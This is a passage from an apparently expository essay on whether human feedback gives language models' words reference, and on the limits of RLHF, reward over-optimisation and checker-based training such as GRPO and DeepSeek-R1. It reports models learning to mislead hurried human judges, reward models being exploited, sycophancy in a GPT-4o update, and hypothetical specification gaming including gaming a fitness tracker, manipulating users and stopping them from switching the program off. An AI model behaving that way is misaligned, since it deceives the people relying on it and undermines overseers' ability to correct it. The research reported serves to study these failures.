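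It is also unclear whether the states would track the facts or the judges' beliefs about them. If the judges share a misconception, training strengthens states that carry information about their beliefs. When the judges are right, their beliefs match the facts, so the training can't separate the two. Philosophers have long debated the same problem for the frog, whose cells might have the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided if one treats theories of representation as scientific explanations.

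In a blog post about the published paper, though, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents, which matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. Perhaps a state could meet their conditions and be about something close to "answers that these raters accept" rather than about Canberra. It would still be about something outside the text.

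### Two identical models with different histories

Two thought experiments show what kind of difference post-training is supposed to make. In the first, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call Swamp LLM, someone sets a network's parameters at random, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a trained chatbot. The network would write the same sentences as the chatbot, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that these would not refer to anything, because no process had selected the network's states. Even a little further training would begin to change that.

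Lucky Pre-Training is a closer comparison. One model is trained on text prediction and then on human preferences. Another is trained only on text prediction but happens to end up with exactly the same parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that this lucky model refers to whatever text prediction alone can ground. The states that preference training grounded in the first model would be ungrounded in the lucky one.

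These two models would give every possible answer with the same probability, so a developer who cared only about correct answers would have no reason to prefer either one. On this account, human judgement contributes to reference only by being part of the model's past. Preference training may also make answers more accurate, but that is a separate effect.

Some philosophers think a theory of representation shouldn't depend on history in this way. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, points out that researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to explain how it performs the tasks people use it for now. It proposes that a system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is whatever it does to contribute to those functions. The ancient Romans, for instance, wanted concrete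 that would last in seawater. Minerals in the concrete formed tiny plates that resisted fracture, and the abstract counts this as their function even though the Romans knew nothing about the minerals.

The proposal makes functions independent of training history, so a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions would have that function even if its developers had trained it only to predict text. A base model could then represent the world as soon as someone used it to answer such questions, without any human feedback. The same seems to follow for Swamp LLM.

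### Reference from text prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that training a model to predict text can sometimes select internal states because they track something beyond the text. This is most plausible when the best way to predict the next token is to keep track of whatever produced the sequence. Their main example is a board game.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Playing a disc in Othello flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. The moves the network predicted were nevertheless almost always legal. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activations, which it did with few errors.

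A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, without changing the list of moves. Othello-GPT's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no sequence of legal moves could reach. The network was therefore using its record of the board to predict moves, and training had presumably kept that record because it improved prediction.

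The intervention matters because it shows that Othello-GPT's internal states affect what the model predicts. A resemblance between those states and the world would not be enough for reference, since there is some mapping between almost any two structured sets. But Othello is an unusually favourable example, because a position determines exactly which moves are legal, whereas the facts about Australia don't determine what somebody will write about it.

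Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can briefly set a standard that depends on the world, for example by giving a few colour words with their numerical codes and asking for the code for cyan. They don't extend either suggestion to everything a base model writes.

### Can so little training matter so much?

Grindrod's objection to the argument from human feedback is that it would be odd for "a relatively marginal procedure" to determine whether a model means anything. GPT-3 impressed people before anyone tuned it with human feedback, and people only started asking whether models mean anything because models write so well.

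Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how capable a system is and whether its states mean anything are separate questions. Simple animals have states that represent things, and a very complex system might produce impressive output without having such states. Human feedback doesn't need to make the model more capable, as long as it gives the model's states a standard of correctness that depends on the world. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their blog post, noted that engineers also tune simple controllers until the controllers' internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a thermostat's controller represents temperature, because they don't claim that representing something requires a mind.

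This answers the charge of oddness but makes the conclusion more modest. A theory that might also apply to a thermostat does not explain why a chatbot's paragraphs seem so meaningful. On the other hand, post-training matters more than it did in 2024. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

Grindrod prefers to ask directly about the meaning of a model's words, without first settling what its internal states represent. On one theory Grindrod uses, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, people who know someone personally keep the name attached to that person, and everyone else can use the name by joining the practice. A language model can't contribute to keeping a name attached to its bearer, but it can use the name as most people use "Aristotle". Its sentences would then be meaningful because the language already is, even if its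 internal states represent nothing.

### Whose contact with the world?

Cojocariu (issue dated 2023, published 2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects among a model's states but denies that this gives the model its own connection to the world. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the frog's own contact with flies shaped the detector. In RLHF, a rater who has contact with the world compares an answer with what she believes and returns a judgement, which the model receives only as a number. The model's history of selection therefore "borrows its world-connection" from the raters.

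This is an accurate description of the training, but it isn't obvious that borrowing is a problem. A child may learn which mushrooms are poisonous entirely from a parent's corrections, without ever getting ill, and the child's belief is still about mushrooms. Cojocariu could answer that the child has seen and touched many other things, much like Harnad's point about blind people. The disagreement is then about whether a system can get all of its contact with the world second-hand or needs some of its own. The frog example can't settle this, because every animal has some contact of its own. Philosophers developed teleosemantics by thinking about animals, so nobody had to decide whether the theory required such contact.

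Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their use of words such as "heavy" and "outside" changes with the weak gravity and the lack of breathable air. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, because its states follow text about the world and not the world itself. This mistake doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer. An old map of Paris is still a map of Paris, even though it is wrong about the new streets. The Mars example is better evidence that a model needs new information from somewhere to remain correct.

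### Intentions and language communities

Teleosemantics may also be the wrong theory for words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of what the speaker intends. In one of their examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she has seen the animal. Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though the sentence is true on her listeners' interpretation, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant.

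Sita has the intention if a thought about flying mammals led her to use the word, even if she didn't consciously plan to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even this kind of intention, partly because a model encodes both senses of "bat" as the same vector and partly because all of its training teaches it to predict tokens. If a chatbot mentions bats when asked about flying mammals, the reader supplies the meaning by treating the chatbot as if it were a competent speaker.

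Neither of these reasons is strong. The vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence when it enters the network. But Grindrod explains that each layer replaces it with a new vector that depends on the surrounding words, so a model can represent the bat in a cave differently from the bat in a cricket match. And RLHF rewards whole answers that the model wrote itself, rather than training it to match the next token in a document.

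Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but whose sentences mean very different things. If its speakers wrote text with the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English. Text prediction therefore can't be sensitive to the difference in meaning.

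Judgements of truth could be, however. Suppose "Canberra" is the English* name for Sydney. An honest judge who speaks English* would reject "Canberra is the capital of Australia", while an honest English speaker would accept it, and training on their choices would push the model in opposite directions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't consider this variation, and training on such choices wouldn't give the model any intentions. But the example shows how truthfulness comparisons can supplement text with a signal that depends on what the sentences mean to the people judging them.

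Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker needs much less to refer to something. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was Gödel's. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Her word "Peano" refers to him because she picked it up from a community that uses it for him. Language models picked up their words from the same community, so perhaps their words refer too.

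Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, so a speaker who picks up a name must also intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen expected this reply. They answered that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it, and that they see no clear argument that models lack it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a chain of communication connects a model's names to the people its training text mentions. It argues that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false, and looks to design intentions to explain how.

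Neither of the main views gives human feedback much of a role in making a model's words refer to things. If belonging to a language community is enough for reference, a base model's words already refer by the end of pretraining. If a speaker needs real intentions, someone would have to explain how rewarding some answers over others could create them. Human feedback is decisive only on theories such as teleosemantics, which require a history of selection but no intentions.

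### Selection without human judges

Even within teleosemantics, reference does not require people. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of the robot's movements. Training keeps some of these models' states because they help the robot bring about a particular result. Attaching a language model to a robot would not have this effect by itself. In an earlier system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot to carry out, but was not trained further on whether the steps worked. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body added nothing to what the language model's words referred to.

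Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions can also be applied to models that learn from software tests or proof checkers, which they don't discuss. Suppose a test runs a model's program and checks that it sorts a list. An internal state that carries information about what the program will do helps the model pass, and training would keep it for that reason. By their conditions, the state is about the program's behaviour on a computer, which is a real event outside the text.

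The state's content might go no further than that. Even if the list is called "rainfall", the program passes the test whether the numbers are rainfall measurements or bus fares. For a state to have the function of tracking rainfall, the test would have to depend on rainfall, for instance by comparing the program's forecasts with readings from a rain gauge. Such a test would provide a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense.

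A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules, so training with one would select states that track valid steps. This standard of correctness is strict and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is less clear whether these states refer to anything, because philosophers disagree about whether mathematical objects exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave a similar question open for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other symbols. Proof checking also wouldn't select states that track facts about the world, such as which city is the capital of Australia.

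An answer key could also connect a model's words to the world. A program that rewarded the model for answering "Canberra" and penalised it for answering "Sydney" would select the same states as the judge in the simplified case. A person would probably write the key, but for many questions a measuring instrument could supply the answers instead.

So if teleosemantics is right, and reference doesn't require first-hand contact or intentions, human feedback can be enough to connect some of a model's words to the world, provided that it rewards answers for being true. The connection doesn't make those answers reliable. The argument also doesn't show that human feedback is necessary, because it requires only that training selected states for the information they carry. Human approval is one way to select them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's own examples of the board game and the robot involve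 others.

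## Human approval as a substitute for a measure of success

If human judgements connect a model's words to the world, they do so only where people reward answers for being true. Developers have a more practical reason to care whether people do that. In RLHF, approval takes the place of a measurement of success that nobody knows how to make. The argument for relying on it goes something like this:

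1. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, so it needs a score for every answer.
2. For most of what people ask a chatbot to do, nobody can write a program that computes a good score.
3. People live in the world and know a lot about it, so they can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written.
4. A model that learns to win people's approval will therefore learn to give good answers.

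Reinforcement learning needs a score to work. The claim about programs is also plausible. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI, asked in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) how anyone could compute an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. The code is easier to score than the joke, for which nobody has an objective test. A developer could run the Java and Python programs on the same inputs and compare the results, though this wouldn't show whether the new code was readable.

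The claim about recognition holds better for some tasks than for others. A person can judge a poem from the text alone, but judging a diet plan requires knowing what happens to the people who follow it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that human comparisons are not ground truth in the way that answers in a mathematical dataset are. Labellers work under time pressure, reasonable people disagree, and a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

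So the conclusion follows only if we also assume that the answers people approve of are mostly good, and that they remain so once training has pushed a model towards whatever wins approval.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose each rater compares a correct answer with an incorrect one and picks the correct one 75% of the time. If five raters judge each pair and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 25 raters, it is right more than 99% of the time.

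But suppose the raters all get the same quarter of the questions wrong, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more expert. The majority is then right 75% of the time, however many raters vote. Most real cases probably lie in between. If the raters all get the same 15% of the questions wrong and make independent mistakes on the rest, each rater can still be right 75% of the time overall. A majority of five would be right about 84% of the time, and adding more raters could not raise that above 85%.

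Training on human votes can make the mistakes that raters share worse. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 60% of the time, and is then trained hard on the votes of raters who all fail on the same quarter of the questions. The model learns to answer the other three quarters correctly almost every time, but its accuracy on the questions that fool the raters falls from 60% to nearly zero. Its overall accuracy rises to about 75%. The same training would lower the accuracy of a model that started at 80% to about 75%.

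A slight bias shared by raters can have a large effect. Raters who are in the same condition when they judge may lean the same way, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is then likely to learn the bias. In the paper's example, a bias raises the probability that raters prefer one of two evenly matched answers from 50% to 53%, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a reward gap of 0.12. If the language model initially gave the two answers equal probability, training with β at 0.1 would raise the favoured answer's share to 77%.

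### How firm are the labels?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choices. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. On one trial in five, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant preferred an answer that explained how the name "morning star" might have passed from Venus to Lucifer. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

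This suggests that people often have no firm preference between two answers. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because an ordinary project records the original choice. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels in a public dataset only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Wu then trained reward models on that dataset after swapping the winner and loser in some of the pairs. The average reward gap between winning and losing answers halved in a small model when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were. A developer could easily have missed this, because the usual check is how often the reward model predicts the winner. With 10% of the labels swapped, that figure dropped by less than one percentage point.

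Random mistakes in the labels tend to weaken the reward, while mistakes that raters share can point it in the wrong direction. If 80% of people prefer answer A and a developer reverses 30% of the labels at random, 62% of the labels still favour A. A reward model fitted to those labels still ranks A first, but the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. The effect also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters are probably least sure about the close pairs, so their real mistakes are likely to fall there.

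The reward model adds errors of its own. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on comparisons in which people had picked a clear winner. A publicly available model picked the same winner 57% of the time on coding questions and 71% of the time on mathematics, while a proprietary model did so 74% and 88% of the time. Some of the people had presumably chosen the wrong answer.

### AlphaGo with human ratings

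Karpathy used a thought experiment to argue that approval is a poor substitute for success. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was rewarded for winning games. Karpathy imagined training it with RLHF instead, with labellers choosing which of two board positions they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate what Karpathy calls their "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to play moves that led to highly rated positions.

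Karpathy thinks this would have failed for two reasons. People might like a position that isn't winning. The program would also find bizarre positions that are not good but get a very high score from the reward model, because they are unlike anything in the comparisons. Karpathy considers this second problem much worse, and says it happens with language models too. A chatbot may start to answer many prompts by repeating the word "the", because the reward model for some reason rates this as excellent. Developers can add such answers to the comparisons as bad examples, but further training produces new ones, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

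Karpathy still considered RLHF worth doing, largely because choosing a good answer is easier than writing one. But he complained that developers can't keep running it and expect the model to keep improving the way AlphaGo did.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise answers against a reward model before it stops being a useful guide. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

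They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score closely:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

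Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. The constant a sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and b sets how soon over-optimisation outweighs the improvement. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for instance, reinforcement learning raises the gold score to a peak of about 1.36 when d is 2.7, and the whole gain is lost by the time d reaches 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

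Random error in the small reward models can't fully explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve. Then only half of any apparent gain is real, but the true score still rises whenever the apparent score does. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers that differ too much from those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Karpathy expected AlphaGo to find this same weakness.

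Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although the reward models hardly did better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one and reached its best gold score at nearly the same divergence. Penalising divergence, the usual safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

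Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also described these methods' results well. Correcting for the length of the answers didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

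Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a developer can gain by collecting more comparisons. In their account, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the divergence the developer allows. The task resembles picking the largest of M random draws from a bell curve, where each new draw is less likely than the last to beat the best so far. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%, even if the developer allows enough divergence to benefit. By the formula, the developer should also allow more divergence as comparisons accumulate, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

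Aouad and colleagues tested this with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. The formula fitted well, but a version without the square root fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. The pattern also held when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels.

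Both experiments used a model in place of people, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its raters but not how far the raters depart from the truth. Gao and colleagues note that labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that this is a further source of over-optimisation. The noise that Aouad and colleagues added also did not include errors shared by all raters.

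### Convincing answers and correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the gap between approval and truth directly, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more when they were right.

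For the questions, the researchers trained one model against a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained another against a general reward model based on users' votes between chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

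RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judges' behaviour a good deal:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
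| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the judges of the question-answering models were only slightly better than chance before the models were trained on human feedback. In one case they were worse than chance afterward. They used the full three minutes both times, so they hadn't become careless. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible and included quotations full of economic statistics. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

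In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the cause of these results. They found major bugs in the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model can't learn to be right from such examples, so it is not surprising that it became more persuasive instead.

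Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. With a newer language model and some minor fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared, but the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, the result reversed, and RLHF appeared to make the model's answers much more accurate. They did not repeat the other two experiments, but they found that the software had also cut short about 35% of the programming prompts. They say they are not questioning the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

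Training on human approval reinforces whatever wins approval, whether the model is right or only sounds right. Wen and colleagues had accidentally removed most of their models' chances to be right, so their experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence about the judges, who approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers even though they had three minutes, a financial incentive and the passage in front of them. Similar errors are likely on any task that is too hard for the model but looks easy to the rater.

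### Is there a ceiling?

Even a model that never exploits its raters may be unable to improve much beyond what they can appreciate. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a program can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue. Similarly, they argue that a program trained to match experts' answers might have explained physical events by the spirits in things five thousand years ago, and by the will of God a thousand years ago. People moved past those ideas by running experiments, but a program trained only to agree with experts could not have done the same.

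Training on human approval limits a model to what its raters can recognise. Because raters can recognise better work than they can produce, the model could still write better poems than any of them. The argument that a model can surpass people is much stronger for a game like Go, where a move that every spectator thought was a mistake can still lead to a win. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from the results of its own games, found strategies that changed how people play.

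Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, so they do not object to feedback just because it comes from people. A strange recipe that every expert would have rejected can still earn such a report, so a program that learns from these reports can go beyond expert opinion. A developer could therefore keep relying on people but limit the program less, by asking them to judge a result after they have experienced it.

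But waiting for results can be expensive. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a panel discussion at which the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a program learn to steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider. If the program made a mistake, the beam would melt the pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, as in Go, but that experiments on a real physical system always take time and money. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning suits areas where a program can learn from small mistakes. Prejudgement allows an expert to reject a dangerous plan before anyone carries it out, an advantage the essay hardly considers.

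Karpathy's views have also changed. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had convincingly trained a language model at scale on real rewards in an open domain. By December 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he was describing how models trained on automatically checked puzzles in mathematics and code had developed strategies that look like reasoning. This is progress on problems with checkable answers, but it does not answer his question about jokes and summaries. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he also considers reward functions in general unreliable and easy to game.

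### Outcomes don't specify what people want

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement-learning systems do what people intend, makes a related objection to Silver and Sutton. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers their program for improving a user's fitness, which is rewarded for a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the program could earn more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If it were powerful enough, it could drug the user to make them sleep longer, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner.

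Researchers call this specification gaming, which DeepMind (2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark does the same thing.

Silver and Sutton's proposal addresses this by letting the user's satisfaction adjust the mix of measurements. Byrnes replies that if every available mix leads to bad behaviour, choosing cleverly between them won't help. The user's reported satisfaction is also just another signal, which a capable program could raise by pressuring or manipulating the user.

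Byrnes's most alarming examples require a program that can overpower people and anticipate their attempts to stop it. He accepts that for now developers can watch what a program does, switch it off and correct the reward. He also doesn't prove that every mix of measurements is bad, and the user of a modest fitness program would probably notice the paint shaker. But the paint shaker example doesn't require great intelligence, and it shows a real limit of grounded rewards. The count accurately records how often the tracker moved, but somebody still has to notice that it no longer has anything to do with fitness.

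Even with grounded rewards, people have to decide which results matter and whether the measurements still reflect them. They may be better at this than at predicting whether a piece of advice will work, because they can look at what has already happened.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that gave users' reactions more influence over it. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. At the start of May, OpenAI said that the new version had tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

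OpenAI had made several changes at once, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This is the company's own diagnosis of the combined changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings alone contributed.

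A thumbs-up falls on both sides of Silver and Sutton's distinction between grounded signals and prejudgements. It is a grounded measure of whether the answer pleased the person who asked, and they include "likes" among such signals. But it is only a prejudgement of whether the advice was good, because a user who is told their business plan is brilliant rates the answer before trying to run the business. A model trained to increase such ratings can therefore succeed by pleasing users, even when its advice is bad.

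OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's checks before release included no specific test for flattery, and it went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Testing with more users would not have helped if they all enjoyed the flattery, just as adding raters doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. There were fewer expert testers, but they were looking for something other than whether they liked the answer.

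### Fresh comparisons, experts and assistance

Developers can respond to these problems by collecting new comparisons during training. Each time the language model changes, raters judge its latest answers and the developer trains a new reward model. This directly addresses over-optimisation, because the reward model no longer has to score answers unlike any it has seen. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final score by:

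b × d × log k

In the earlier example, where a was 1 and b was 0.5, the gain had fallen to zero when d reached 7.4. With four rounds, it would be about 5.1 at the same d, nearly four times the best score that a single round can reach. That seems too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every round is as productive as the first, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down if the rounds become too short. Repeated rounds also don't reduce ordinary noise in the reward model. New comparisons can only bring the reward model back into line with the raters, so if the same kind of answer still fools them, each round will teach the model the same mistake.

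Better raters can correct some of those mistakes. People also decided the correct answers to the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, working in groups of three to five with no time limit. The judges who were wrong about half the time had the same kind of passage but only three minutes. So the experiment compared hurried human judgement with careful human judgement, and the careful judgement was good enough to serve as the standard. As Wen and colleagues point out, careful judgement is too expensive to use on every answer in a large training run. Hiring experts raises the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe but doesn't remove it, since their examples of prejudgement are experts' opinions.

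Another way to improve raters is to give them help from another model, which could break a problem into smaller parts, write tests for a program, criticise an answer or argue against it. One of the misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed every test that the judges wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the full set. It would have had about a 2% chance of passing three tests picked at random from that set. The judges' own tests were too simple and too predictable, and a program that generates varied tests could fix that without the judge needing any expert knowledge.

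Helping someone judge an essay or a piece of advice is harder, because the assistant's criticism may itself be wrong. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the ones raters most need help with. If the assistant also learned from human approval, it may have learned to sound convincing to the same people. A rater who can't tell whether the answer is right may also be unable to tell whether the criticism is right.

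## Rewards computed by answer checkers, tests and proof systems

Some tasks don't need a human rater. A program can compare the result of a calculation with an answer key, run software against tests, or verify every step of a formal proof. Such checkers can grade millions of answers cheaply, and flattery doesn't raise the score. But they test only what somebody wrote them to test, and for many requests nobody knows how to write one.

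### One training step

Most open models that learn from checkers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Suppose a mathematics problem has the reference answer 42, and the model writes eight solutions. Two end in 42 and get a reward of 1 each. The other six get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves +0.75 for each correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong solutions, in proportion to these numbers.

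The standard version also divides by the spread of rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare results. A single correct solution among eight gets +2.65, while four correct solutions get +1 each. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checkers' errors, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this division.

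If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and would fail all 16 of 16 attempts about 44% of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, it will fail all 16 about 98% of the time. So a checker mainly helps with problems that the model already solves sometimes.

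Every step in a solution receives the same reward, so training also reinforces a mistaken step if the solution is still judged correct. Over many solutions, steps that usually lead to wrong answers should still become less common. As in RLHF, the algorithm also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model and limits the gain from changing an answer's probability in a single update.

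An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. This is difficult because the model may still correct a mistake later in the answer, and the second network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage may be that it needs less computing power and is easier to use.

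*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes this kind of training as "guess-and-check". The model trains on its own guesses with the usual next-token objective, weighting each guess by its reward. A checker's scores have a fixed zero point, unlike a reward model's.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any example answers or human comparisons (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, *Nature*). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped the usual imitation stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

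The model was prompted to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. Simple rules determined the reward. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer, and for programming problems it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model received an additional, equally weighted reward for using the markers correctly. The researchers avoided reward models for these problems because they had seen language models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

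At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek set β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from where it started. With a checker, DeepSeek could also train the model for much longer than Karpathy thought possible with RLHF.

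R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the model's most common answer over several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both figures are far above the average for human contestants. The model also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

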